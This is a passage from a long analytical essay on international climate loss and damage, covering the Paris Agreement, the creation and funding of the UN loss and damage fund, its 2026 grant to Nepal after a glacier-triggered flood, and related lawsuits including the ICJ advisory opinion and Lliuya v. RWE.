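Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, the islands and the least developed countries said they would not accept an agreement without a separate provision on loss and damage. The United States and other developed countries would not accept one that could lead to liability. Burkett calls these demands the two red lines, and the final agreement met both.

The Paris Agreement has a separate article on loss and damage, Article 8, in which governments "recognize the importance of averting, minimizing and addressing" it. They say they *should* improve understanding, action and support "on a cooperative and facilitative basis". In paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the agreement, they add that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation" (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session*, 2016).

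Negotiators also dropped several other provisions. A draft of 5 December still mentioned financial support for loss and damage, but the final Article 9, on finance, covers only emissions cuts and adaptation. Earlier drafts also included a body to coordinate help for people displaced by climate change. Australia opposed it, and negotiators settled on a task force to write recommendations.

In *What countries agreed to under the Paris Agreement (Part 2)*, Raman reports that the United States and the EU settled the liability clause in private with the Maldives, Saint Lucia, Jamaica, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu, and that most developing countries learned of it too late. Her unnamed source thought the bargain might also have secured the reference to 1.5°C. If so, the islands gave ground on compensation to win their best-known success. That is plausible, since the same few governments cared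 most about both, but one anonymous source is weak evidence. Nicaragua's minister, Paul Oquist, asked the closing session to delete the clause, arguing that it would strip future generations of legal rights, but the presidency only noted his remarks.

Oquist probably overstated the legal effect. Paragraph 51 concerns only Article 8, and it is part of a conference decision, which Burkett explains is not binding unless the treaty gives it force. Existing international rules against harming other countries' territory remained available, and later court claims relied on them. An earlier draft had put the exclusion in the agreement itself, along with a promise not to prejudice existing rights. Moving the exclusion to the decision weakened it but dropped the promise, and Burkett thinks the islands may have gained more than they lost. The political effect was larger, because anyone who raised compensation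 again in the UN talks would be reopening a settled bargain.

### The case against paying

Developed countries had several reasons for resisting, and some of them were good.

Climate Funds Update cites estimates that loss and damage could cost developing countries $447–894 billion a year by 2030. If a court divided that cost among countries by their emissions since 1850, as reported in the table in the first section, the United States would owe 18–20% of it, or roughly $80–180 billion a year. No court has ordered anything like this, and the underlying estimates are very uncertain, but a government that accepts liability in principle can't know in advance how much it will owe.

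Some negotiators also rejected the moral premise. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, argued at Copenhagen in 2009 that for most of the industrial era people had not known their emissions did harm. Ed Davey, for the United Kingdom, told reporters in Warsaw that "we do not accept the argument on compensation", though he accepted a commitment to help the poorest countries adapt. Stern's argument applies to a shrinking share of total emissions, since more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was emitted after 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

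The difficulty of proving cause was a better argument against lawsuits than against a levy. A storm might have happened without warming, and many countries contributed to whatever warming made it worse. Callahan and Mankin's estimates make cause easier to establish but leave wide ranges of uncertainty. The 1991 pool largely avoided the problem, because anyone can measure sea level and the formula divided the cost without assigning each flood to an emitter.

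The exemption of China and the Gulf states from the duty to provide finance became harder to defend after Vanuatu made its proposal in 1991. Since 1990 China has emitted more than the United States, and some Gulf citizens are now richer than most Europeans. Developing countries could answer this objection by pointing out that developed countries had not fully met the duties they accepted in 1992, and that China's emissions look much smaller per person, but neither answer explains why a wealthy oil exporter should have no duty at all.

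American negotiators also questioned whether a new fund was necessary, since it might only duplicate the work of the humanitarian agencies, development banks and insurance schemes that already helped after disasters. Developing countries replied that this help fell far short of the need and that their governments paid most of the cost themselves, often by borrowing.

### Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh

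At Glasgow in 2021 the Group of 77 asked for money without mentioning liability. On 11 November it proposed to "establish the Glasgow Loss and Damage Facility" within the UNFCCC's financial system, as quoted in *Third World Resurgence*, with new money on top of funds for adaptation and cutting emissions. Under the proposal, officials would spend 2022 working out how to run the facility. The proposal drew on an earlier one by small island states, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Deferred not defeated* (2021).

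Developed countries offered to fund only the Santiago Network, a UN body that arranges technical advice. Their negotiators said they had no mandate to agree to a facility, Down To Earth reported, and the proposal for one never entered a draft of the closing text. Developing countries got a "dialogue" instead, and Guinea, speaking for the group, expressed "extreme disappointment". Five philanthropies did offer $3 million for the facility, and the Belgian region of Wallonia committed €1 million, according to the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre (2021).

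A year later, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, the same group asked for much the same thing. Pakistan now chaired the group, and floods there that summer had affected 33 million people and displaced eight million. Delegates argued over the agenda for more than 48 hours before they agreed to include finance for loss and damage, according to Carbon Brief. They agreed on the understanding that the result would not involve liability or compensation.

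Rich countries first offered a "mosaic" of solutions, such as insurance and early warning systems. Midway through the second week, the EU changed its position and offered to support a fund if the money went to the most vulnerable countries, a wider group of donors contributed, and countries made stronger commitments on emissions, including a peak in global emissions by 2025. Critics quoted in Eco-Business' *COP27* thought the EU was trying to divide the developing countries. Tuvalu endorsed the offer before its alliance had taken a position. But Scientific American's *COP27 Summit Yields ‘Historic Win’ for Climate Reparations* reported that the bloc of 134 countries stayed united enough to isolate the United States, which then gave in.

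The conference agreed to establish a fund "for responding to loss and damage", to help developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change. Governments did not say who would pay or how much. RenewEconomy described the EU's conditions as partly met, while Energy Monitor reported that developing countries had rejected the EU's demands on emissions and donors. The two accounts could both be right if the condition that was met was the wording "particularly vulnerable". Governments left the question of donors to a committee and did not adopt the stronger commitments on emissions. Frans Timmermans, who led for the EU, asked the closing session whether he should walk away and "kill a fund that vulnerable countries have fought so hard for", but he did not walk away.

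### Why the answer changed in 2022

There are several candidate explanations, and comparing three conferences helps to test them.

| | Warsaw 2013 | Glasgow 2021 | Sharm el-Sheikh 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries largely united | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recent disaster dominated the talks | Typhoon Haiyan | No | Pakistan floods |
| Campaigners pressed for compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
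| Liability already excluded | No | Yes, under Article 8 | Yes |
| Finance for loss and damage on the formal agenda | No | No | Yes |
| EU willing to back a fund | No | No | Yes, from the second week |
| Outcome | Mechanism without money | Dialogue | Fund without assured money |

The bloc's unity can't explain the change in 2022 by itself, because the bloc was also united in 2013 and 2021. Campaigning can't explain it by itself either. Campaigners staged "die-ins" in Paris, spoke for the cause at every conference and helped to keep a thirty-year-old demand alive, but their part in 2022 was not noticeably different from their part in 2021. The floods in Pakistan made refusal look worse and gave Pakistan, which chaired the bloc, an urgent reason to hold it together. But Typhoon Haiyan had also shocked delegates in 2013, and the Philippines did not get a fund that year.

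Many observers credit the EU with the agreement, and its shift did come immediately before it. But the shift itself needs explaining. The EU had asked for emissions cuts and new donors in return for the fund, got little of either, and accepted the fund anyway. If it had simply favoured the fund, it would not have attached such conditions, so the bloc of 134 developing countries seems to have had some leverage. The EU badly wanted a text on emissions, and those countries could have withheld their consent to any text. Putting finance on the formal agenda made that threat more credible, because the conference could no longer treat the subject as outside its remit, as developed countries had at Glasgow.

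The exclusion of liability does not explain the timing either, since developed countries had secured it in 2015 and still refused a facility in 2021. But it helps explain why they could agree to a fund at all, and why they agreed to this one. The American government would hardly have joined a consensus on the 1991 pool, with its compulsory formula, even after the floods in Pakistan. A fund with voluntary contributions was a much smaller concession. The first pledges fit this reading. They totaled about $661 million by the end of the Dubai conference in 2023, or roughly 0.15% of the lower estimate of losses in 2030.

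My best guess is that these causes worked together, but three conferences are too few to tell how much each one mattered. The absence of liability had made it easier to agree, and the bloc's unity, the floods and the place on the agenda made it harder to refuse again.

### The 2023 bargain

A Transitional Committee of 24 members, 14 from developing countries and 10 from developed ones, was responsible for designing the fund. It met five times in 2023, and its members disagreed about who should host the fund, who should pay into it and who should receive money from it.

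Developed countries wanted the World Bank to host the fund, arguing that it could start sooner there and would attract more money. Developing countries feared that this would make the fund less accountable to the UNFCCC, where they have an equal say. Votes at the World Bank depend largely on financial contributions, and the United States is the largest shareholder. Developing countries accepted a compromise in which the Bank would host the fund for an interim four years if it met certain conditions, and the fund would have its own board and an independent secretariat.

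The committee failed to get developed countries to commit to leading the funding effort beyond initial contributions. The fund's governing document gives no target for its size. All contributions are voluntary and open to any government, which also avoided the argument over whether China and the Gulf states should have to contribute. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted COP28 and has no duty to provide climate finance under the 1992 lists, pledged $100 million on the opening day.

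Eligibility was harder to settle. Developed countries wanted the fund to concentrate on a limited number of particularly vulnerable countries and on gaps left by existing institutions, such as displacement and harm that has no price. Developing countries wanted it to be open to all of them and to cover everything from the weeks after a disaster to years of reconstruction. They disagreed about the fund's structure for a related reason. Separate sub-funds would have let donors earmark money for their preferred uses, while a common pot would have left more of the choice to the board.

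The governing document keeps the phrase "particularly vulnerable" without listing the countries it covers. It gives emergencies, sea-level rise, relocation and reconstruction as examples of what the fund may pay for, and leaves most of the rules for dividing the money to a board of 26. Developing countries hold 14 seats, including two each for the small island states and the least developed countries. Governments adopted the document on the first day of COP28 in Dubai, 32 years after Vanuatu's proposal. The islands had gained seats on the board, but the board cannot require any government to contribute.

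## The loss and damage fund and the Nepal flood of 2026

Almost three years after governments adopted its founding document, the loss and damage fund had not paid out any money. In August 2026 a flood in Nepal killed well over a thousand people. The fund's 26-member board, on which developing countries have a majority, then had to decide for the first time whether to help a single country after a single disaster.

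### Rules for the first grants

The fund is part of the UNFCCC's financial system and takes guidance from the yearly COP, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. The World Bank looks after the money and hosts the fund's staff, while the board is based in the Philippines. The United States, the country with the largest share of past emissions, pledged $17.5 million at Dubai but withdrew from the board in March 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office.

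The other members struggled to agree on how to start. In Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*, the Barbadian board member Elizabeth Thompson recalls that they still had no consensus the day before one meeting was due to end, and she offered to lock her colleagues in the room until they reached one. By the next day they had settled on a start-up phase, the Barbados Implementation Modalities, with $250 million for grants.

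A country can request between $5 million and $20 million per project from the loss and damage fund and does not have to repay it. The fund's board planned to accept applications for six months from December 2025, according to News Ghana's *Loss and Damage Fund Approves US$250 Million for Climate-Hit Nations*. Governments can apply directly or through one of the larger climate funds. Since April 2026 the fund can also pay a grant straight into a national budget, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026). Such a grant gives the receiving government more control than a project run by a UN agency would.

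At least half of the money must go to small island states and least developed countries. The board has since raised the total to $342 million, so these countries' share is at least $171 million. That would pay for eight grants of the largest size or 34 of the smallest.

### Pledges, requests and payments

| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by 27 countries | $822 million | March 2026, unchanged in November |
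| Received | about $497 million | 7 July 2026 |
| Allocated to the start-up phase | $342 million | July 2026 |
| Requested in 176 applications from 119 countries | $2.8 billion | July 2026 |
| Set aside for Nepal, including fees | $21.6 million | 22 October 2026 |
| Paid out | nothing | November 2026 |

The March pledge total comes from Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*, and the figures for requests and allocations come from a statement the fund issued after its board's July meeting (FRLD, 2026). AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026), published during COP31, confirms that the fund had paid out nothing. The largest pledge is still the United Arab Emirates' $100 million, followed by Germany's $98 million, France's $53 million and the United Kingdom's $52 million.

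Using the World Bank's accounts, Palmuu (2026) reports in *Loss & Damage Fund* that on 7 July governments had not yet signed agreements for $196.61 million of their pledges, and had not yet paid $128.25 million for which they had signed. Subtracting both from the total pledged leaves about $497 million received. The Bank expects a further $48 million in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. These sums add up to almost exactly the signed but unpaid amount, so the Bank seems to assume that governments will sign no new agreements.

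About $27 million of the money counted as available was in promissory notes the fund had not yet cashed. Richard Sherman, the South African board member, objected to "spending what we actually don't have". His French colleague and the World Bank replied that such notes are unconditional and as good as cash. Sherman had reason to be cautious, because earlier that year the United Kingdom had halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, an older and much larger UN fund.

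The fund has very little uncommitted money left. The board had $196.5 million available to commit before its July meeting, where it committed $100 million, with $92 million for grants and the rest for oversight fees. That should leave $96.5 million, although Palmuu's article puts the remainder at less than a million. Subtracting the money for Nepal from the $96.5 million leaves about $75 million, if no other money has come in or gone out since. The co-chairs warned in July that the fund could run out of capital by the end of 2027.

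At the same meeting, developing countries on the board wanted the fundraising strategy to speak of "urging" new contributions, the word governments had used at Dubai, while developed countries preferred "encouraging". The board settled on "urging". Developing countries also wanted a high-level event in 2026 at which governments would make new pledges, but developed countries rejected the idea. The first formal round of refilling the fund can begin in 2027 at the earliest.

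Almost 100 of the 176 applications to the fund came in on the last day, 15 June, Pakistan's board member Ali Tauqeer Sheikh told Dawn (*Frontline communities face longer wait for funds*, 2026). Four, from Haiti, Jamaica, Nigeria and Ivory Coast, were ready for a decision in July, but the board postponed them until December to compare them with the rest. Harjeet Singh, who leads the Fill the Fund campaign, pointed out that those four would have used about 30% of the original $250 million. The postponement is easier to defend than the size of the allocation, because with so little money to give, approving the first four to arrive would have favoured governments with the staff to write proposals quickly.

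Sheikh expected the board to approve around a dozen requests at its tenth meeting, in Manila in December 2026. As of late November, the meeting had not yet taken place. AFP puts the total to be awarded there at $92 million, but the board raised the allocation by exactly that amount in July, so the two figures may have been confused.

### How large the need is

The $2.8 billion that governments requested is a poor measure of need, because no project could ask for more than $20 million. If every applicant had asked for the maximum, the total would have been $3.5 billion. The average request was $15.9 million, not far below the limit.

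Estimates of the damage itself are more than a hundred times larger. Down To Earth (2026) reports that the Fill the Fund campaign cites research putting economic loss and damage in developing countries at an average of around $400 billion a year by 2030. Estimates of this kind come from models, not from adding up repair bills. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino produced one of the most widely used, $290–580 billion a year by 2030. They used integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy, and counted the damage that remains after people have adapted. The $447–894 billion that Climate Funds Update cites looks like the same range in newer prices, since both ends are 1.54 times the older figures.

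The results depend heavily on how much damage the modeller assumes for each degree of warming. Such models also leave out much that has no market price, which makes the estimates too low. But they include losses that households, insurers and governments would cover themselves, so the estimates don't show how much one fund would have to pay. Even a rough estimate is enough for a comparison with the fund, though. At $400 billion a year, everything governments have pledged since 2023 would cover about 18 hours of losses, or about a week if the estimate is ten times too high.

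### What happened in Nepal

On the morning of 26 August 2026, a mass of bedrock broke off Langtang Lirung, a mountain near Nepal's border with China, taking the glacier on top with it. It fell from about 5,200 metres to the valley floor. Heath (2026), in *Climate change a 'likely contributing factor' in deadly Nepal floods*, gives its volume as 110 million cubic metres. The fall shook the ground so hard that the US Geological Survey first recorded it as an earthquake.

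According to Keating, McSweeney and colleagues (2026), in *What can – and cannot – be said about global warming's role in the 2026 Himalayan floods*, debris and melting ice then hit the Lhende river and briefly dammed it. When the dam burst, a wall of water and rock went down the valleys. The Trishuli river rose nine metres in half an hour at Galchhi. The flood destroyed villages, bridges, border posts and hydropower plants.

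Reported tolls differ, partly because they come from different days and cover different territory. Down To Earth's *Climate change likely intensified Nepal’s cascading flood disaster* (2026) gives 1,386 dead and 5,130 missing as of 12 September. Within a week, ČT24's *Změna klimatu hrála významnou roli při zemětřesení v Nepálu* (2026) reported 1,400 dead and more than 6,000 missing in Nepal, plus about 40 dead and over 500 missing in China. In October, a regional research centre for the Himalayas counted 1,451 dead and 5,745 missing. Its figures may cover both countries, since they are close to the sum of the 12 September count and the Chinese one.

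This doesn't explain why counts of the missing rose by about a thousand in mid-September and then fell. By then, officials had identified only a small fraction of the bodies, so the lists were bound to change. The most precise figures the reports allow are about 1,450 confirmed dead and 5,000 to 6,200 missing. Hindustan Times' figure of at least 1,000 deaths was already well out of date when it appeared.

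The money figures differ because some are estimates of losses and others are estimates of the cost of recovery. The head of Nepal's disaster authority said on 4 September that the flood had destroyed property and infrastructure worth at least $2.5 billion, and the government later put total losses at about $2.7 billion. A joint assessment by the disaster authority and the planning commission put the cost of recovery at $4.77–4.78 billion. Rebuilding usually costs more than the destroyed property was worth, because prices rise and engineers build to a higher standard. The $20 million from the fund is about 0.7% of the losses and 0.4% of the recovery cost, and newspapers have printed both percentages.

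### The role of climate change

World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists that studies how warming affects extreme events, published its analysis on 17 September as *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*. The group normally estimates how much more likely warming has made a heatwave or a storm, but it gave no such estimate this time because the disaster was a chain of events that began inside a mountain.

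The scientists found that warming had weakened the slope in several ways. The altitude above which the ground stays frozen had risen by about 100 metres per decade, so ice that held cracked rock together was thawing. The glacier had retreated by about half a kilometre since the 1990s and no longer supported the rock as well. July and August were the hottest on record locally. August was about 5°C warmer than normal, and climate change accounted for 1.5°C of that, according to Reuters' *Climate change likely to have helped trigger Nepal glacier collapse, scientists say*. Meltwater from heavy snow the previous autumn may have added pressure in the cracks.

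But the rock already had a weak structure, and a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in 2015 may have damaged it further. The scientists therefore called climate change a "destabilising factor" and not the fundamental cause. They did not determine whether the collapse would have happened without it, according to ETV Bharat's *Climate Change Made Deadly Nepal Glacier and Rock Collapse More Likely* (2026). To attribute the whole event to climate change, they would have needed evidence linking air temperatures to temperatures and water pressure deep in the rock, and then to the failure of the slope. Avalanches of this size happen roughly once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, so there is also no long record for comparison. News reports that called the avalanche "climate-induced" went further than the analysis.

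This uncertainty would seriously hinder anyone suing an oil company or a government over the flood. It matters less for the fund, whose mandate covers loss and damage "associated with" the effects of climate change. This test is looser than causation, and the board can meet it without blaming any particular emitter. Poor countries gave up compensation as a right when they accepted a voluntary fund, but in Nepal's case they also avoided a dispute over proof, which they might have lost.

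The analysis also supports Nepal's claim that the harm was unavoidable. The scientists judged that no existing warning system could have given people in the worst-hit places enough time to escape.

### The extraordinary meeting

Nepal wrote to the fund on 31 August and asked the board to "take a special decision to respond rapidly, directly and effectively". It needed a special decision because the application window had closed in June. The board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, more than seven weeks later.

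At the meeting, the fund provisionally set aside $20 million over four years, the most a country can request for one project, and $1.6 million in fees. It released no money, because Nepal must still submit a full proposal and the board must approve it. Hindustan Times expected the board to consider the proposal in December, while CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* reported no firm timetable.

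Board members from developed countries backed the decision but insisted that it should not bind them next time. Jan Dusik, for the EU, said it was not a precedent, though the board could learn from it. Sheikh answered, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning." Georg Børsting, the Norwegian co-chair, later told AFP that the only precedent was that the board had shown it could hold such a meeting.

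The argument continued at COP31 as governments drafted guidance for the fund. The Arab Group and the Philippines wanted the board to develop a procedure for rapid payments, and China wanted a deadline for it, so that the next disaster would not require another special meeting. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, written for Third World Network, that the EU called this "micro-managing". The adopted text encourages the board to draw lessons from the start-up phase and from its response to Nepal, but does not mention rapid payments. Calls for larger contributions got shorter from draft to draft, and the final text no longer even mentioned "adequate and predictable resources".

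The developed countries' caution about setting a precedent has some merit. With about $75 million uncommitted, the fund could pay for only three more decisions of the same size. Automatic payments after every major disaster could empty it within a year and leave nothing for countries slowly losing land to the sea. However, the same governments could solve this problem by contributing more, and in July they had declined even to hold a pledging event.

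### Whether the fund is a token

In *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, Schalatek (2026) warned in March that the fund could remain "a largely empty shell" even if its board wrote good policies. The Fill the Fund campaign makes a similar complaint about the response to Nepal, which was in the tens of millions, while developing countries together need hundreds of billions.

Børsting answers that no single fund will ever meet all of the demand, and he is right. Paying out $400 billion a year would take roughly twice what rich countries now give in development aid for all purposes. But a fund can fall far short of that and still be much larger than the present one. If the board divided its $342 million equally among the 119 countries that applied, each would receive $2.9 million, which is less than the fund's minimum grant. The board will have to turn most of them away for lack of money,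 however good their proposals are.

A grant may help some recipients much more than others. Twenty million dollars would cover a negligible share of Nepal's reconstruction, but it is about a third of the roughly $60 million that Tuvalu's economy produces in a year. Reserving half of the money for small islands and the poorest countries therefore makes the fund more useful than one would expect from its total, though only for the few countries that the board selects.

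The other co-chair, Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez of the Dominican Republic, told AFP, "We are not an emergency response fund. This is not humanitarian aid." Other agencies do provide humanitarian aid. After the flood, the UN and its partners launched an appeal for $49.6 million, and in September the United States announced $31 million for Nepal's recovery, more than it had ever pledged to the fund. A four-year project also warrants more careful review than a shipment of tents.

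Still, the fund's governing document allows it to pay for emergencies, and a government planning to rebuild needs to know early how much it will have to borrow. Jamaica's case shows how long the normal process takes. Hurricane Melissa, the worst in the country's history, struck in October 2025, and the fund's co-chair at the time gave much the same answer about humanitarian aid. More than a year later, Jamaica was still waiting for a decision on its application, one of the four that had been ready since July.

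Nepal got a quicker answer because the developing countries on the board demanded one, and their seats made them difficult to ignore. But they had no comparable way to make the fund larger. Governments had pledged $822 million by March 2026, and the total was the same in November, after the flood. The money for Nepal therefore came out of what other poor countries hoped to receive.

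## Claims in court by states and people harmed

The loss and damage fund can spend only what governments choose to give it, but a court can order anyone under its authority to pay. People from Peru, Indonesia and Australia's northern islands have therefore sued companies and a government, and Vanuatu has asked the UN's highest court what states owe one another. These cases have produced some useful statements of law, but no money so far.

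### How the question reached the World Court

The campaign began with law students at the University of the South Pacific, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. They wanted the International Court of Justice to set out what existing law required of governments on climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, according to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026).

Vanuatu could not simply sue a large emitter, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. But the Court also gives advisory opinions, and no single country can block the UN General Assembly from requesting one. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, so Vanuatu was able to start the process once other small and poor states joined it.

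On 29 March 2023, with the support of more than 130 states, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do to protect the climate for other states and for present and future generations, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm. States and international organisations took part in record numbers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

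### The duty to prevent harm

In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges found duties in the climate treaties, the law of the sea and human rights law. But the most important duty for victims comes from custom, meaning rules that states have long treated as law whether or not they signed a treaty. Under this duty, a state must not let activities on its territory cause significant damage to the environment of others. The judges traced the rule to an arbitration that ended in 1941, over a smelter at Trail in Canada whose fumes were harming farms across the American border. Because the rule is customary, it also binds a country that has left the Paris Agreement.

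Unlike the damage in the Trail case, the flooding of an atoll can't be traced to a single source, because every country emits. The judges decided that the duty applies anyway. It arises from the overall risk, to which states contribute "in markedly different ways", even if one state's activities would be insignificant in isolation.

The required standard of care is *due diligence*. A state must use all the means at its disposal, including laws, enforcement and control of private companies. It breaks the duty only if it fails to take measures within its power, even if warming continues. The standard is stricter for states with more money and technical capacity, and it gets stricter as a country develops. The judges declined to apply it by simply sorting countries into developed and developing. This weakens the argument that China or a rich Gulf state owes little because of how the 1992 lists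 classified it.

The Court also narrowed governments' freedom to choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the targets must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A court with jurisdiction could order a state to replace an inadequate target. But the judges gave no formula for dividing the effort among countries, so a government accused of doing too little can still argue that other countries are responsible for the shortfall.

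The judges address fossil fuels in one short passage, which campaigners have quoted ever since. They wrote that a state *may* commit a wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate, "including through fossil fuel production", consumption, exploration licences or subsidies. This does not ban new oil fields, but it makes it hard for an exporter to argue that only the countries burning the oil are responsible for it.

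Some participants wanted the Court to apply the "polluter pays" principle directly between states. The Court refused because no climate treaty contains the principle, so a victim has to show that the polluter broke a rule.

### The conditions for reparation

A state is responsible for a wrongful act even if nobody can show damage, and it must then stop the act and perform its duty. But to get reparation, which can mean repair, compensation or a formal apology, the injured state must prove a wrongful act, an injury, and "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between them.

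In the Court's analysis, the wrongful act is the failure of care, not the emissions themselves. This seems to make claims considerably smaller than one might expect. Callahan and Mankin's country estimates, described in the first section, compare the actual world with one where a country emitted nothing after 1990. A court would presumably have to compare it with a world where the country emitted what a diligent government would have allowed. If a state emitted 100 units and due diligence would have cut that to 70, only the harm from the other 30 would count.

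The judges divided the question of causation into two steps. A claimant must first link an event or trend to human-caused warming, which scientists can often do, and then link the damage to a particular state or group of states, which the claimant must argue case by case. The judges conceded that the causal link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution. They rejected both the argument by some governments that nobody can prove causation for something as diffuse as climate change and the argument by others that the Court should presume it.

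If a claimant can prove that the defendant caused the damage but not the exact amount, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum that it considers fair. The International Court of Justice did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during its invasion. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

The Court rejected several governments' argument that the climate treaties replaced the ordinary law of responsibility, so the exclusion of liability that rich countries obtained in 2015 does not protect them from claims under general law. Each injured state may sue each responsible state separately. An uninjured state may also sue to stop a violation, but it can't claim money for itself. Small island states have the same remedies as other states. Individuals can bring an international claim against a state only where a specific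 treaty allows it.

The judges left open when the duties began. They cited the IPCC's finding that about 58% of emissions up to 2019, including carbon dioxide from deforestation, came before 1990. If a future court decided that states had no relevant duty before 1990, more than half of those emissions would be excluded from any claim.

The judges were also cautious about future generations. They described people alive now as trustees who must pass on dignified living conditions, and they held that governments must give "due regard" to future people's interests when carrying out existing obligations. But fairness between generations only guides the interpretation of other rules. It can't override them and creates no separate right to compensation, so lawsuits on behalf of young and unborn people need another legal basis. In terms of the earlier model, the judges required a welfare weight above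 zero for future people but didn't say how large it should be.

### What an advisory opinion can compel

An advisory opinion is an authoritative statement of law, but it binds no state, not even those that asked for it. The obligations it describes, however, are already binding.

To turn the Court's advisory opinion into an order, Vanuatu would need a defendant that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. China, Russia and the United States have no general acceptance in force. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom do, with exceptions that a claimant would have to get around. Even a binding judgment depends on the loser's cooperation, because the winner's last resort is the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto.

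Vanuatu therefore went back to the General Assembly, which backed the opinion on 20 May 2026. allAfrica reports 141 votes in favour, 28 abstentions and 8 votes against (Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen). The abstainers included India, Qatar, Nigeria and Turkey, which was about to host COP31, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*.

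The Nation's *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling* reports that the American deputy ambassador, Tammy Bruce, objected to "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels and saw no basis for the further report that the resolution requested from the UN Secretary-General. The United States had earlier urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution. American officials probably expected the court's opinion to be useful to somebody, since they tried to have the resolution withdrawn.

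The opinion hasn't been of much use in climate negotiations. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, Saudi Arabia opposed any mention of it in the final texts, calling this a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express. Because the talks work by consensus, one government can block wording that most of the others support.

National courts have been more receptive. Internazionale reports that judges have already cited the opinion, including those who found that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Judges in such a case have authority over the government being sued, while the World Court lacks authority over most large emitters.

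### Lliuya v. RWE

A lawsuit against a company in its home country has the same advantage. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz, Peru, sued RWE, a German electricity company that has burned a lot of coal. His house lies below Palcacocha, a lake swollen by a melting glacier. A flood from the lake in 1941 killed at least 1,800 people.

Lliuya wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of protecting his property, equal to its share of the world's emissions, rather than compensation for damage already done. His lawyers first put that share at 0.47%, which came to about €17,000 of the roughly €3.6 million the works would have cost. They later used 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions, as the law firm Ashurst notes.

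His claim relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets property owners require anyone interfering with their property to stop. The rule, which normally applies to neighbours, also covers imminent interference and does not require the owner to prove fault. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 because it did not regard RWE as legally responsible for the interference, according to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025).

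Judges from the appeal court in Hamm visited Huaraz in May 2022 and heard experts for two days in March 2025, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025). The court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood from the lake reaching the house within thirty years at about 1%. They expected any water that did arrive to be too shallow and slow to seriously damage the building. On 28 May 2025 the court found that this was not an imminent danger and dismissed the appeal.

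Lliuya lost because the court found the flood risk to his house too low. It never had to decide how much of that risk came from warming, or how much of the warming came from RWE. The risk itself was hard to estimate because it depends on how often rock and ice fall into the lake, and that may change as the mountain thaws.

The judges did accept, however, that section 1004 can apply to a large emitter even if the property is on another continent. If the danger had been serious enough, RWE might have had to pay in proportion to its emissions. *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025*, by C2LI (2025), likewise summarises the ruling as finding that the claim was legally sound if the alleged facts were true, but that the evidence did not support them.

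Both sides claimed victory. *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), by Germanwatch, a German environmental group that supported Lliuya, presents the principle as historic. RWE (2025) said the attempt to create a precedent had failed and warned that liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

I think Germanwatch is closer to the truth about the law, but RWE has a point. The judges did not need the principle to dismiss the claim, so other German courts are free to disagree, and the country's highest civil court has not ruled on it. RWE's worry about the scale of liability is also reasonable. A company that had to pay 0.38% of the $400 billion a year that campaigners cite for developing countries' losses would owe about $1.5 billion a year.

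### A case lost in Australia and one open in Switzerland

Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai live on Boigu and Saibai, low Australian islands in the Torres Strait, between the mainland and Papua New Guinea. In 2021 they sued their government for negligence on behalf of all Torres Strait Islanders. According to *Appeal puts climate duty of care back in the spotlight* (Cosoleto, 2026), they wanted orders requiring the government to protect the islands, including by cutting emissions in line with the best available science.

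On 15 July 2025 Justice Michael Wigney accepted much of the claimants' factual case but ruled against them. He wrote that climate change was "ravaging" the islands and found that, in several years, the government had set its emissions targets without real regard to the science. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Pabai decision* explains that he followed an earlier appeal ruling in holding that negligence law does not extend to setting emissions targets, because that is a matter of government policy. He also held that the law gives no compensation for the loss of a culture.

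The World Court issued its opinion eight days later. The opinion alone could not have reversed this result, because Australian citizens cannot automatically enforce in Australian courts a duty that Australia owes to other states. In May 2026 Australia voted for the UN resolution that backed the opinion. In July its lawyers opposed the islanders' appeal in court.

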